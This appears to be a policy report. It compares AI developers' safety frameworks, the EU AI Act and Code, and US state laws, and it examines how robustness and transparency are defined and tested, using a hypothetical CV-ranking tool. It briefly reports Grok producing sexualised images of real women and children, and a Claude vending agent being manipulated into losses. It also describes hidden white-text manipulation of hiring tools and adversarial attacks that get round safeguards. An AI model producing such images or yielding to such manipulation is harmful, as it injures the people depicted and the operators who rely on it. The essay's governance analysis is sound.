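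A day earlier, Anthropic had published its safety report on a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, and concluded, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research.

If the policy had required an observed doubling, Anthropic could have waited. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had reviewed the company's August risk report with access to the unredacted text. According to Zinner, METR calculated from the report's figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by mid-July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

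The same facts might lead to different conclusions under other developers' frameworks. An expected doubling would not meet Google's threshold, but an observed factor of 1.97 might well count as "substantially accelerating" if AI had caused it. Both would fall far short of OpenAI's factor of five.

There is a good reason to act on expectations, because research speeds up before finished models show evidence of it. In its 2 November filing, Anthropic admitted to investors that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

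However, outsiders cannot check a forecast they have not seen. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. METR said Anthropic's redactions prevented it from discussing some material, including forecasts for future models. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could help other AI developers move faster.

Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. It plans to record all critical AI development activity, use AI to search the records for threats, pursue ambitious security research and systematically test its models' behaviour. The policy also recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, such as a strong argument that even a malicious insider with full access could not use a model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic does not commit to meeting these recommendations alone, but it promises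 to delay development if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if they all have strong safety measures and its own fall short.

Anthropic's original policy was stricter. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the company had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped that approach in February 2026, arguing that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace.

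OpenAI worded a different case more cautiously, announcing in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Reaching that conclusion takes much less evidence than showing that the model has such capabilities. Anyone comparing two such announcements needs to check whether each company observed the capability, expected it or merely failed to rule it out.

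### Who makes the decision

At all four companies, insiders decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic is relatively specific about the process. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, have the final say on each risk report. They must then share the unredacted report with the board, the Trust and at least 200 employees. About once a year, an outside reviewer checks whether the company has followed its main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right.

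The policy also requires an outside review of a report's conclusions if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information readers would need to assess the risk. A model is highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automated research. It is unclear how this applies to the November announcement, in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold but did not attribute this to any existing model. The Trust can request an outside review in any case.

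Google refers to an "appropriate governance function" without saying who belongs to it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, praises the framework's new, lower thresholds and stronger security but finds its governance section thin, with limited accountability to anyone outside the company. This criticism seems fair, because outsiders cannot tell whether the people who approve a release are also responsible for selling it.

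### What the EU Code and US state laws add

GovAI describes these voluntary frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU. The laws keep much of the frameworks' structure, including each company's freedom to choose its thresholds, but they have their own definitions of harm.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI helps developers show that they meet their mandatory duties under the AI Act. Its Safety and Security chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI have signed that chapter, but Meta declined. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds that the Act contains relatively little on malicious misuse, whereas the Code requires extensive measures against it.

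The chapter names four systemic risks that every signatory must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over a model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. This list is broader than any of the developers' own because it includes fundamental rights.

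The Code sets no figure for acceptable risk. Each signatory defines measurable tiers of risk, based at least on what the model can do, and must include at least one tier that the model has not reached. It has to justify why the risk at a given tier would be acceptable and leave a safety margin for errors in its tests. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must not go ahead until it has reduced the risk. The Commission's AI Office can question the reasoning, a role that the companies' voluntary frameworks don't give to any outside authority.

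The Code is also stricter about internal responsibilities. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a signatory must assign four responsibilities: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance. The signatory must describe this arrangement in the framework it prepares under the Code, and a reference to an "appropriate governance function" would not be enough.

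A developer's best-known framework may therefore be the wrong document to consult for legal compliance. OpenAI's framework has no threshold for manipulation, and Anthropic's has none for manipulation, cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how the company's practices align with the Code and California's law. Anthropic also handles legal requirements in separate documents. A customer who wants evidence under the Code should ask for these separate documents.

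California's SB 53 has the most precise definition. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model in one of three ways:

- It gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
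- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The hospital attack with 150 deaths exceeds the figure of 50, but it might not qualify if criminals directed the model at every step, because the attack would then have had human oversight. OpenAI's definition would exclude the same attack because it caused too few deaths. Anthropic states that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and does not adopt any legal definition, so its risk reports do not necessarily show whether a risk is catastrophic under California's law.

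The law's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework that describes their thresholds for catastrophic risk. If they change it significantly, they have 30 days to publish the new version with their reasons. California can fine a company for ignoring its own threshold, but not simply for choosing a lenient one. A company that keeps the required framework separate from its voluntary policy may also be able to break a promise in that policy without breaching its duty to follow the framework.

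New York's RAISE Act was amended to be closer to California's law. The version the legislature first passed covered harm involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with lawmakers. The amended act follows California's definition and also requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it. They must report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days for most incidents in California. The act applies from January 2027.

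Neither state's definition of catastrophic risk covers discrimination by a hiring tool, even if it affects a million people, because it causes no deaths, serious injuries or property damage in a single incident.

### The Grok images

A harm outside these definitions became a scandal at the start of 2026. From late December 2025, users of the social network X asked xAI's chatbot, Grok, to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis, underwear or less. Grok posted many of the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI first restricted the feature to paying users, then in mid-January announced blocks on edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

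None of the acceptance criteria in xAI's August 2025 framework concerned sexual images, so the company could have met all of them even on the day Grok produced the most sexual images. California's definition of catastrophic risk did not cover these images either, and OpenAI's definition of severe harm would not cover them.

The position under the EU Code is less clear. xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter, not the chapters on transparency and copyright. Besides four named risks, the Safety and Security chapter gives examples of others for signatories to consider, including child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent. xAI therefore had reason to consider this harm.

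It did not necessarily have to treat the harm as systemic. Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and much simpler "nudification" apps had been altering photographs to make people look naked for years. But the Act also describes a systemic risk as one that can spread widely, and few apps could spread the harm as widely as a chatbot built into a large social network. The Commission could argue either way.

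The EU dealt with the problem more directly in a July 2026 amendment, which added a prohibition to Article 5 of the AI Act. A provider may not put a system on the market if it is intended to generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a system with another purpose if such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable and adequate measures to prevent it. The recitals explaining the ban mention the widespread use of such systems but do not name Grok.

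A general chatbot such as Grok would fall under the second part. Its provider has to anticipate foreseeable misuse, including attempts to get round the safeguards, and correct failures that people report. The recitals suggest measures such as filtering training data, training the model to refuse and checking its outputs. Professional users break the rule if they make such material on purpose, but not if the system produces it by accident.

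This approach to safety is very different from the developers' frameworks. The provider must show that its safeguards prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of producing it. There is no minimum number of victims, and the provider does not choose its own threshold.

For adults, the ban covers only realistic depictions of identifiable people that show intimate parts or sexually explicit activity. It excludes realistic images of partial nudity that show neither. Many of the Grok images put women in bikinis, so a system that produced only such images could fall outside the ban, depending on how much the bikinis covered. Other laws might still apply. In January 2026, the European Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms.

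### Why developers keep the scope narrow

Developers also address harms that are not catastrophic. Anthropic does so through its usage policy and its research on AI's effects on society, and wants to keep its safety framework focused on the most serious risks. Google (2026) has content safety policies and a Prohibited Use Policy that cover areas such as child safety and sexual content.

Severe risks arguably need their own process. A company can learn from complaints about a rude or biased answer and correct the model, but it has to look for a capability that could cause a pandemic before anyone uses it. OpenAI's criteria follow this reasoning. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a capability counts only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

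OpenAI gave a similar reason for leaving out persuasion, saying that it did not fit the framework's criteria and belonged elsewhere in the company's safety work. OpenAI's first framework had described a critical level of persuasion, at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, accepted in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society and OpenAI's other teams should handle milder forms, but thought that no response by society could cope with a model that persuasive. He argued that the purpose of such a framework is to track risks long before they become problems.

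His objection fits the developers' own logic, since persuasion at that level could be catastrophic. The Grok case supports a different objection. xAI had another policy for everyday harms, and its terms of use prohibited pornographic depictions of real people, but those terms were mainly rules for users. They did not commit xAI to testing the image feature before release, and they neither set a limit on failures nor named anyone who could stop the launch. Developers have a good case for handling catastrophic and everyday harms separately, but only if they have a working process for the everyday ones.

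Any bias tests of the model underlying the software company's CV tool probably belong to that second process. The company should explicitly ask for the test results in its written agreement with the model's developer.

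## How robustness is defined and tested

Test results help an employer only if the CV tool performs about as well on real applicants' CVs as it did in testing. Definitions of robustness differ on which changes in conditions count, how far performance may fall, and whether the term covers deliberate attacks as well as accidents.

### "Any" circumstances or "a variety of" them

ISO and IEC have published two definitions of robustness, so anyone who cites "the ISO definition" needs to specify which one. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025), their technical report on testing neural networks, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, describes robustness as an AI system's ability to maintain its level of performance under "any circumstances". The newer draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, uses the same phrase. ISO/IEC TS 5723, the vocabulary from which NIST took its definition of "safe", uses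 "a variety of circumstances" instead. NIST adopts that wording in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), the AI RMF chapter on trustworthiness.

Testing can never prove that a system performs well under all circumstances, because nobody can try every case, but one bad result is enough to disprove it. BSI, the British standards body, explains that a neural network has too many possible inputs to test them all, and that its performance on some inputs may not represent its performance on others.

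"A variety of circumstances" has the opposite weakness of being too easy to satisfy. The software company could try the tool on three file formats, find that it handles them all, and truthfully report that it had tested it in a variety of circumstances.

An experiment at Anthropic shows that testing a system in a narrow range of conditions can be misleading. Gardhouse and colleagues describe how the company let its Claude model run a small vending business in its own offices. The first attempt lost money, and an improved version did much better. But the improved version lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console when the Wall Street Journal hosted it. Further tests in Anthropic's offices might never have revealed the problem.

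Formal methods can sometimes prove mathematically that a property holds for every input within a defined region, which testing cannot do. Genorma's catalogue entry for *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes a standard on how to select and apply these methods. But the methods require a mathematical description of the region. An engineer can specify "every version of this photo in which no pixel changes by more than 2%", but there is no comparable formula for every CV layout that an applicant might choose.

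Both definitions come with text that narrows them. ISO/IEC's draft 24029-3 calls "any circumstances" a general goal and requires the tester to define the system's domain, the range of inputs it is supposed to handle. The tester then states whether the assessment concerns unusual conditions inside the domain or conditions outside it. In the draft's example of speech recognition for German as spoken in Germany, background noise is inside the domain and Austrian German is outside it. For a tool that ranks CVs written in Spanish, a smudged scan would be inside the domain and a CV in Catalan would be outside it.

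NIST describes robustness as the goal of maintaining performance across a broad set of conditions, including unanticipated uses. It also says that a system in an unexpected setting should perform in ways that minimise potential harm to people. For example, a hiring tool that cannot read a CV should pass it to a recruiter rather than rank it last.

The tester's written list of circumstances therefore matters more than whether a definition says "any" or "a variety". The ISO/IEC draft requires this list from anyone who claims to follow the draft. NIST recommends clearly defined and realistic test sets but leaves the metrics and thresholds to human judgement.

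### A formula for robustness

Tamponi and colleagues distinguish what should be robust from what it should be robust to. Some measure of a system's performance should stay stable under perturbations, which are changes in the system's input or surroundings under which its performance is tested.

Freiesleben and Grote (2023), in *Beyond generalization*, offer a more detailed analysis. They argue that a claim of robustness is incomplete until it specifies four things:

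- the target, which should stay stable (here, the tool's accuracy)
- the modifier, which changes (the layout of the CVs)
- the domain, meaning the particular changes that count (ten named layouts)
- the tolerance, meaning how far the target may move (5 percentage points)

"Domain" here means a set of changes, whereas in the ISO/IEC draft it means a range of inputs. With the four parts in place, robustness becomes a simple inequality:

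**A(clean) − A(p) ≤ t, for every perturbation p in the set S**

A is the measure of performance, S is the named set of perturbations and t is the tolerance. Freiesleben and Grote's own formula measures the distance in either direction, so an unexpected improvement would also count as instability, although most buyers care only about a fall in performance.

Their definition is causal, meaning that it concerns what would happen to the target if only the modifier changed. The software company should therefore put the same CVs into new layouts. If it instead compared applicants who use plain layouts with applicants who use unusual ones, the second group might score differently because their careers are harder to judge.

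Suppose the company has 1,000 CVs that experienced recruiters have already sorted by whether the candidate is worth interviewing. On clean copies in a plain layout, the tool agrees with the recruiters 90% of the time. The company then converts all the CVs into ten unusual layouts. Accuracy is 89% on nine of them and 79% on the tenth, which has two columns, so the average is 88%. When testers then alter the CVs to mislead the tool, accuracy drops to 55%. Before testing began, the company had set its tolerance at a drop of 5 points.

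The tool is not robust to this set of ten layouts, because the formula requires the fall for every layout to be within the tolerance and the two-column layout causes a fall of 11 points. The average fall is within the tolerance, at 2 points, but the formula does not use the average. The tool would be robust to the other nine layouts, so the company could pass by leaving the two-column layout off its list.

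An average also depends on how the tester weights it. If only 1 in 100 unusual CVs has two columns, weighting by frequency raises the average to 88.9%, but the tool is no more accurate for the applicants who use that layout. If 500 of a year's 20,000 applicants use it, an 11-point fall means the tool misjudges about 55 more of them. If the layout is standard in one country, the robustness problem may also be a discrimination problem.

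The choice of target matters just as much, because a single accuracy figure does not distinguish false alarms from missed cases. Tamponi and colleagues contrast a video filter for children, which should let nothing harmful through even if it blocks some good videos, with a shoplifting detector, whose owner may accept false alarms to catch most thieves.

Suppose 200 of the 1,000 CVs deserve an interview. On clean copies, the tool misses 40 of those 200 and wrongly recommends 60 other candidates, making 100 errors. When the CVs have an unusual layout, it misses 100 good candidates and wrongly recommends 20 others, making 120 errors. Accuracy falls from 90% to 88%, well within the tolerance, but the share of good candidates that the tool finds falls from 80% to 50%.

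A robust tool can still be useless, so a robustness result means little without the clean score. For example, a tool that rejected everyone would be right about the 800 unsuitable applicants and wrong about the 200 good ones. It would be perfectly robust, because its accuracy would be 80% on every layout and on manipulated CVs, but it would never select a good applicant.

The size of the test also matters. With 1,000 two-column CVs, the margin of error around 79% is about 2.5 points either way. With 100, it would be about 8 points, so the true figure could be as high as 87%, which would be within the tolerance.

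### Where deliberate attacks belong

An "adversarial example" is an input designed to make a model err. Freiesleben and Grote describe an attacker who adds noise that people can't see to medical images of harmless moles, which makes the model confidently classify them as cancer. Machine-learning researchers treat resistance to such attacks as one kind of robustness. The regimes differ in how they classify it.

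| Source | Accidental changes | Deliberate attacks |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI RMF | "Valid and reliable", which includes robustness | "Secure and resilient" |
| AI Act | Robustness, Article 15(4) | Cybersecurity, Article 15(5) |
| European drafts | Robustness, prEN 18229-5 | Cybersecurity, prEN 18282 |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3 | Robustness | Robustness |
| Machine-learning research | Natural robustness, or robustness to distribution shift | Adversarial robustness |
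| Developer safety frameworks | Mostly outside their scope | Resistance of safeguards to misuse |

A company could therefore honestly include the 55% result in a report headed "robustness" if it followed the ISO/IEC draft, and omit it if it followed NIST's framework. In that case, the customer would also have to ask for the security file to see the result.

The categories overlap somewhat. NIST notes that resilience is related to robustness and extends to adversarial use. Specialists in the AI Act also classify attacks differently. Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, translate the Act's requirements into checks an assessor can carry out. They place adversarial testing under "technical robustness and safety", a category they take from EU ethics guidelines that predate the Act. Gardhouse and colleagues also read robustness under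 Article 15 as covering attempts to get round a system's safeguards.

Developers generally use the word in that last sense. They want to know whether a model still refuses dangerous requests when people try hard to make it comply. xAI's limit of 1 answer in 20 restricted questions is one such measure. The formula still applies, with the refusal rate as the target and the way people ask as the modifier. A model that refuses every dangerous request may not be robust in other senses. For example, it could still misread a two-column CV.

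Some behaviour by applicants is hard to classify. An applicant might hide white text on a white background, which the recruiter cannot see, to raise their score. This is deliberate and exploits a weakness in the tool, so it looks like a cybersecurity matter. But Article 15(5) refers to "unauthorised third parties", and an applicant is entitled to submit a CV, so a provider could argue that the paragraph does not apply. That argument seems weak, because nobody authorised the applicant to change the ranking in this way.

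Suppose an applicant honestly rewrites their CV in the language of the job advert. This is neither a fault nor an attack. Freiesleben and Grote call similar behaviour "strategic classification", such as making small financial transactions to improve a credit score. If most applicants rewrote their CVs this way, the tool might no longer distinguish strong candidates from weak ones. The company should test for this, whichever heading it reports the results under.

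An attack result also needs more caution than a layout result. Another tester can reproduce the two-column layout, but the 55% figure depends on which attacks these testers tried, and a more skilful attacker might push accuracy lower. Freiesleben and Grote report that common defences tend to work only against certain attacks, so a good score against last year's methods may not hold against newer ones.

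### What Article 15 requires

Article 15(1) of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in those respects throughout their life. Article 15(4) requires them to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. Article 15(5) requires them to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance.

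Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain this division by whether a problem's cause is unintentional, which falls under robustness, or deliberate, which falls under cybersecurity. They point out that Recital 27 does not fit this division, because it includes resilience against attempts to alter a system in "technical robustness and safety".

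The inconsistency has limited consequences for the software company, because it has to meet both paragraphs and cannot escape a duty by calling an attack an accident. The label does determine which standard the company can rely on. If the Commission eventually cites both European standards, following the robustness standard will probably give no presumption of conformity for attacks, and following the cybersecurity standard will give none for odd layouts.

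Nolte and colleagues identify a second tension, between an "appropriate" level of robustness and a system that is "as resilient as possible". The company might argue that 79% is appropriate for a rare layout. But if a simple conversion program would raise the figure to 89%, the tool is not as resilient as possible. Article 8 of the Act allows providers to take account of the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. This probably rules out the most extreme reading, but courts have not yet had to decide.

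Another problem is that the Act regulates systems, while machine-learning research mostly tests models. The difference matters for the CV tool. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical hiring tool as a sequence of steps. Software extracts information from the CV, converts it into numbers, scores the applicant against the job description and produces a shortlist for a human recruiter. Extraction is difficult because CVs vary so much in layout, phrasing and visual elements.

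The two-column failure might well occur at that first step. If the software reads straight across the page, it could attach each job title to the wrong employer. Testing the language model alone would not reveal this error, because the model would correctly score the garbled work history it received.

Conversely, if the tool recognised two-column CVs and sent them to a recruiter, the system could meet its tolerance even though the model was as fragile as before. Article 15(4) allows for this by mentioning backup and fail-safe plans, and the ISO/IEC draft also allows organisational measures. The company would then need to test how reliably the tool recognises the layout, and the employer would need a recruiter with time to read those CVs.

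Article 15(4) also requires providers of systems that keep learning after sale to eliminate or reduce the risk that feedback loops bias the results. For example, if the CV tool learned from employers' interview decisions, and employers mostly interviewed the people it ranked highly, its early mistakes would look like successes. The ISO/IEC draft helps here by requiring testers to check a learning system on both its old and new data.

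Nolte and colleagues treat the choice of metric as one of the problems the Act leaves open. Article 15(2) directs the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, and in the meantime the provider chooses the metric. In *Towards Assuring EU AI Act Compliance and Adversarial Robustness of LLMs*, Bueno Momcilovic, Buesser and colleagues (2024) note that Article 13 requires the instructions for use to include information about robustness and its limitations.

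They count 23 duties in the Act that concern robustness, cybersecurity, safety or closely related ideas, 15 of which fall on providers of high-risk systems. One of the other duties, in Article 50(2), uses "robust" in yet another sense. It requires the marks that identify AI-generated content to be robust, which presumably means they should survive ordinary editing such as cropping. For general-purpose models with systemic risk, Article 55 requires adversarial testing and cybersecurity, but it does not require the developer to show that the model works well inside someone else's hiring tool. The software company therefore cannot assume that the developer already has the evidence the company needs for Article 15.

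### What the technical standards specify

The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks in three parts. Genorma's *CEN/CLC ISO/IEC/TR 24029-1:2023* (2023) records that Europe adopted Part 1 in December 2023 and describes it as background on existing methods. Tamponi and colleagues call Part 1 a harmonised standard, which is misleading. It is a technical report, so it contains information rather than requirements, and citing it gives a supplier no presumption of conformity. Part 2 covers formal methods, and Part 3 is the draft on statistical methods.

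The draft has the most to offer a tester. In outline, the tester has to:

1. define the intended domain and the perturbations that the system should withstand
2. set a threshold for each robustness property before the assessment and justify it in writing
3. test each perturbation separately where possible, and then test meaningful combinations
4. repeat the assessment while the system is in use, at intervals that reflect the risk

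Combinations matter because two small problems can add up to a large one. The CV tool might handle a poor scan or a photograph in the corner of the page, but fail when a CV has both.

The draft describes several kinds of measurement, including the fall in performance, as in the formula above, and the share of individual tests that the system fails. For example, a tester can swap neighbouring letters in a text to imitate typing errors and check whether the output changes. This kind of test takes little work because nobody needs to know the right answer, but for the same reason it cannot show that the original output was right.

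For attacks, the draft suggests setting a maximum size for the alteration and measuring how often the system misclassifies the altered inputs. Testers have to report that maximum with the result, because 55% accuracy is much more worrying after they change three words in each CV than after they rewrite half of it.

The ISO/IEC series sets no numerical thresholds. The tester derives each one from the task, the context and existing good practice. The series also covers only neural networks, so a company whose tool extracts text with hand-written rules would have to adapt the method for that step.

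ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, a structured list of the characteristics that make an AI system good. It classifies robustness as part of reliability, and NIST's framework also groups the two. Tamponi and colleagues cite the standard's list of possible threats to robustness, which includes unfamiliar, biased, invalid and adversarial data, as well as interference and environmental conditions. NIST's framework does not count adversarial data among the threats to robustness. A company can use ISO/IEC 25059 to decide what to look for, but the standard doesn't specify how good a result has to be.

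Europe's robustness standard, prEN 18229-5, has no draft to compare yet. The May 2025 description of the old combined document mentioned high-level requirements for all AI systems and a method for adapting them to particular fields. DIN's entry for the new Part 5 has no description, so it is unclear whether the committee has kept that method. The Spanish guide from AESIA is meant to help in the meantime but is not binding.

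The cybersecurity draft, prEN 18282, is further along. According to its project entry, StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence*, it covers adversarial examples and attempts to corrupt training data or pre-trained components, and is meant to provide objective criteria for deciding about technical solutions. So for now, the company has a better idea of how Europe will expect its system to handle attacks than how it will expect the system to handle ordinary messy CVs.

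### Which definitions the CV tool meets

The same test results lead to different verdicts, depending on the definition and on how the tester applies it.

| Definition or requirement | Accuracy to compare with 90% | Fall | Verdict with a 5-point tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, "a variety of circumstances", averaged over ten layouts | 88% | 2 points | Pass |
| NIST, same wording, each layout separately | 79% | 11 points | Fail |
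| ISO/IEC, "any circumstances", read literally | 55% or lower | At least 35 points | Fail |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, each layout separately | 79% | 11 points | Fail |
| ISO/IEC DIS 24029-3, adversarial robustness | 55% | 35 points | Fail |
| AI Act, Article 15(4) | 79% | 11 points | Misses the company's tolerance, but the Act sets none |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | 55% | 35 points | Misses the company's tolerance, but the Act sets none |
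| Developer safety framework | No relevant figure | None measured | Not tested |

The tool passes in only one row, and a supplier is most likely to quote that one. NIST doesn't specify whether to average, so the supplier could truthfully say yes to an American customer who asked only whether the tool was "robust as NIST defines it."

The ISO/IEC verdicts depend partly on how the company sets up its tests. The draft allows different thresholds for different parts of the domain, so the company could have set a limit of 12 points for two-column CVs if it justified the figure before testing. It could also have treated "unusual layouts" as a single perturbation and reported the average. An assessor might object, since the draft warns against dividing data in ways that skew the evaluation, but the text is open to interpretation.

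### Who should set the threshold

At present, the supplier sets the robustness threshold first under every regime. NIST leaves the decision with the supplier, but under the AI Act an authority can later disagree. Punzi and colleagues, who worked with staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to develop a compliance checklist for hiring tools, ask the supplier to name its own threshold.

Freiesleben and Grote compare a model that supports doctors' decisions with one that filters out emails from fraudulent academic publishers. A fall of 5 points might be dangerous in the first case and barely noticeable in the second, so no single threshold could suit both.

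Even very similar systems can need different tests. Tamponi and colleagues compare two studies of neural networks that detect disease in medical images. In one, researchers attacked a model that detects kidney cancer in tissue samples, using six methods at three strengths each. In the other, researchers trained a model to detect tuberculosis using chest X-rays from a hospital in Shenzhen, China, then tested it on American X-rays. Both teams used the same measure of performance, but neither test could replace the other.

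A supplier that chooses the target, the perturbations, the method of averaging and the tolerance can make almost any product pass. Suppose two companies sell tools that both lose 11 points on two-column CVs. The company that sets a tolerance of 5 points has to report a failure, while the one that sets 12 can advertise its tool as robust. Setting the threshold in advance, as the ISO/IEC draft requires, stops a company from changing it after seeing the results, but the company can still choose a lenient one.

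Tamponi and colleagues argue that generic standards invite this kind of superficial compliance. The Commission asked the standards bodies for at least a range of technical options, with guidance on how to apply them. The Commission's research service wanted a few requirements that apply to every sector but are clear enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues consider this hardly feasible. They propose keeping a general standard for principles and terms and adding detailed standards for each field. The detailed standards would list the likely perturbations and link to a shared collection of current test methods, which providers could help update.

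This would be slow because the European committee has not yet drafted the general standard, and hiring is only one of many high-risk uses. Providers who contribute test methods also benefit from easy ones. The standards bodies would maintain the collection under the proposal, but they would need enough independent experts to reject weak methods.

The case for leaving thresholds open is strongest for the tolerance, which depends on how much harm a mistake does and whom it affects. It is much weaker for the list of perturbations and the method of reporting. Every CV tool will have to process two-column layouts, poor scans, typing errors and hidden text. A standard could require all providers to test these and publish the worst result alongside the average, and still leave the tolerance to the provider and the authorities.

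Even without such a standard, the software company can give the employer the clean score, the score for each layout, the attack results with the limits on the alterations, the number of CVs in each test, and the date it set its tolerance. An employer that considers a 5-point tolerance too generous can then apply a stricter limit to the same figures.

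## What transparency requires, and towards whom

An employer who receives those figures learns something useful about the CV tool, but an applicant it ranked near the bottom may not even know that the employer used it. A law or standard can require transparency and still help only one of them, so comparing these documents means checking who receives the information, what it covers and when it arrives.

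In *Evaluating Dimensions of AI Transparency*, Genovesi, Haimerl and colleagues compared the treatment of transparency in seven documents, including the AI Act, ISO/IEC 22989 and the EU's 2019 ethics guidelines. At least two of the researchers read each document and answered "yes", "no" or "unclear" for 24 criteria. No two documents had fully compatible ideas of transparency. All seven called for information to suit its audience, but only four explicitly named testing or auditing organisations as an audience. The answers involve a good deal of judgement, and many remained "unclear".

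### The ISO/IEC definitions and taxonomy

ISO/IEC 22989 defines transparency separately for organisations and systems. An organisation is transparent if it communicates appropriate activities and decisions to relevant stakeholders in a comprehensive, accessible and understandable way. A system is transparent if appropriate information about it is available to relevant stakeholders.

Only the first definition requires the information to be understandable. Without that requirement, the tool might count as transparent if the software company gave the employer 300 pages of engineering notes that nobody in the personnel department could follow. The word "appropriate" might rule out such notes, but the definition doesn't settle this.

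The AI Standards Hub published a stricter proposal from a workshop meant to inform ISO/IEC's work. It would require "meaningful, faithful, comprehensive, accessible and understandable information". The participants considered "truthful" but preferred "faithful". If a recruiter asks a language model why it gave an applicant a low score, it might answer that the applicant lacks experience with a certain program. That answer would be truthful but not faithful if it accurately described the CV but something else had lowered the score.

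It is also unclear who the "relevant stakeholders" are. Genovesi and colleagues found that ISO/IEC 22989 was the only one of their seven documents whose audiences for transparency did not include people affected by a system they don't use, such as job candidates. A company could therefore follow the ISO/IEC vocabulary and treat the employer as the only relevant stakeholder.

ISO/IEC 22989 has a separate term, explainability, for a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand.

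To help organisations work out which information is appropriate, ISO and IEC published a taxonomy, ISO/IEC 12792, in November 2025. ISO/IEC describes it as applicable to any organisation and any use of AI. The final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Transparency taxonomy of AI systems* (2025), sorts the possible information into four levels:

- the context, meaning the system's relationship with society and the environment
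- the system, including where it is applicable, the organisation's processes and the quality of its performance
- the model, including its technical characteristics and the data behind it
- the datasets, including their origin, biases and maintenance

The software company could describe the system without much help, but it would depend on the model's developer for information about the model and its training data. The company can use the taxonomy to identify which information it lacks, though the taxonomy does not oblige the developer to supply it. The draft also contains a clause on constraints on disclosure, so it does not imply that every item should become public.

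Europe has also adopted the taxonomy, as iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 12792:2025* (2025) records, but adoption alone gives no presumption of conformity. In 2024, before the taxonomy was published, the JRC thought it could be a solid foundation for a harmonised standard if it covered risks to individuals and society. Further work would then have to specify which documents a provider must produce and which criteria they must meet.

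The draft European transparency standard, prEN 18229-2, seems to be that further work. According to StandICT.eu, it contains requirements as well as terminology and guidance. It is primarily for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so the software company is its main reader. Its terminology may add another definition of transparency to the two in ISO/IEC 22989.

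### NIST's "what", "how" and "why"

NIST defines transparency as the extent to which information about an AI system and its outputs is available to the individuals who interact with it, whether or not they know it. The recruiter clearly interacts with the system. The applicant probably does too, even if unaware of it, though it is debatable whether uploading a CV to an employer's website counts as interacting with the tool behind it.

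The NIST AI RMF treats explainability and interpretability as a characteristic of trustworthy AI separate from transparency. Explainability concerns the mechanisms by which a system works, and interpretability concerns what its output means given the system's purpose. In NIST's summary, transparency can show what happened, explainability how the system reached a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what this means to the user.

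For the CV tool, transparency means having a record that an applicant scored 61 out of 100 and missed the cut-off. Explainability means having an account of how the tool extracts skills from the CV and compares them with the advert. Interpretability means the recruiter can understand that 61 indicates a weak match with this advert and does not predict how well the applicant would do the job.

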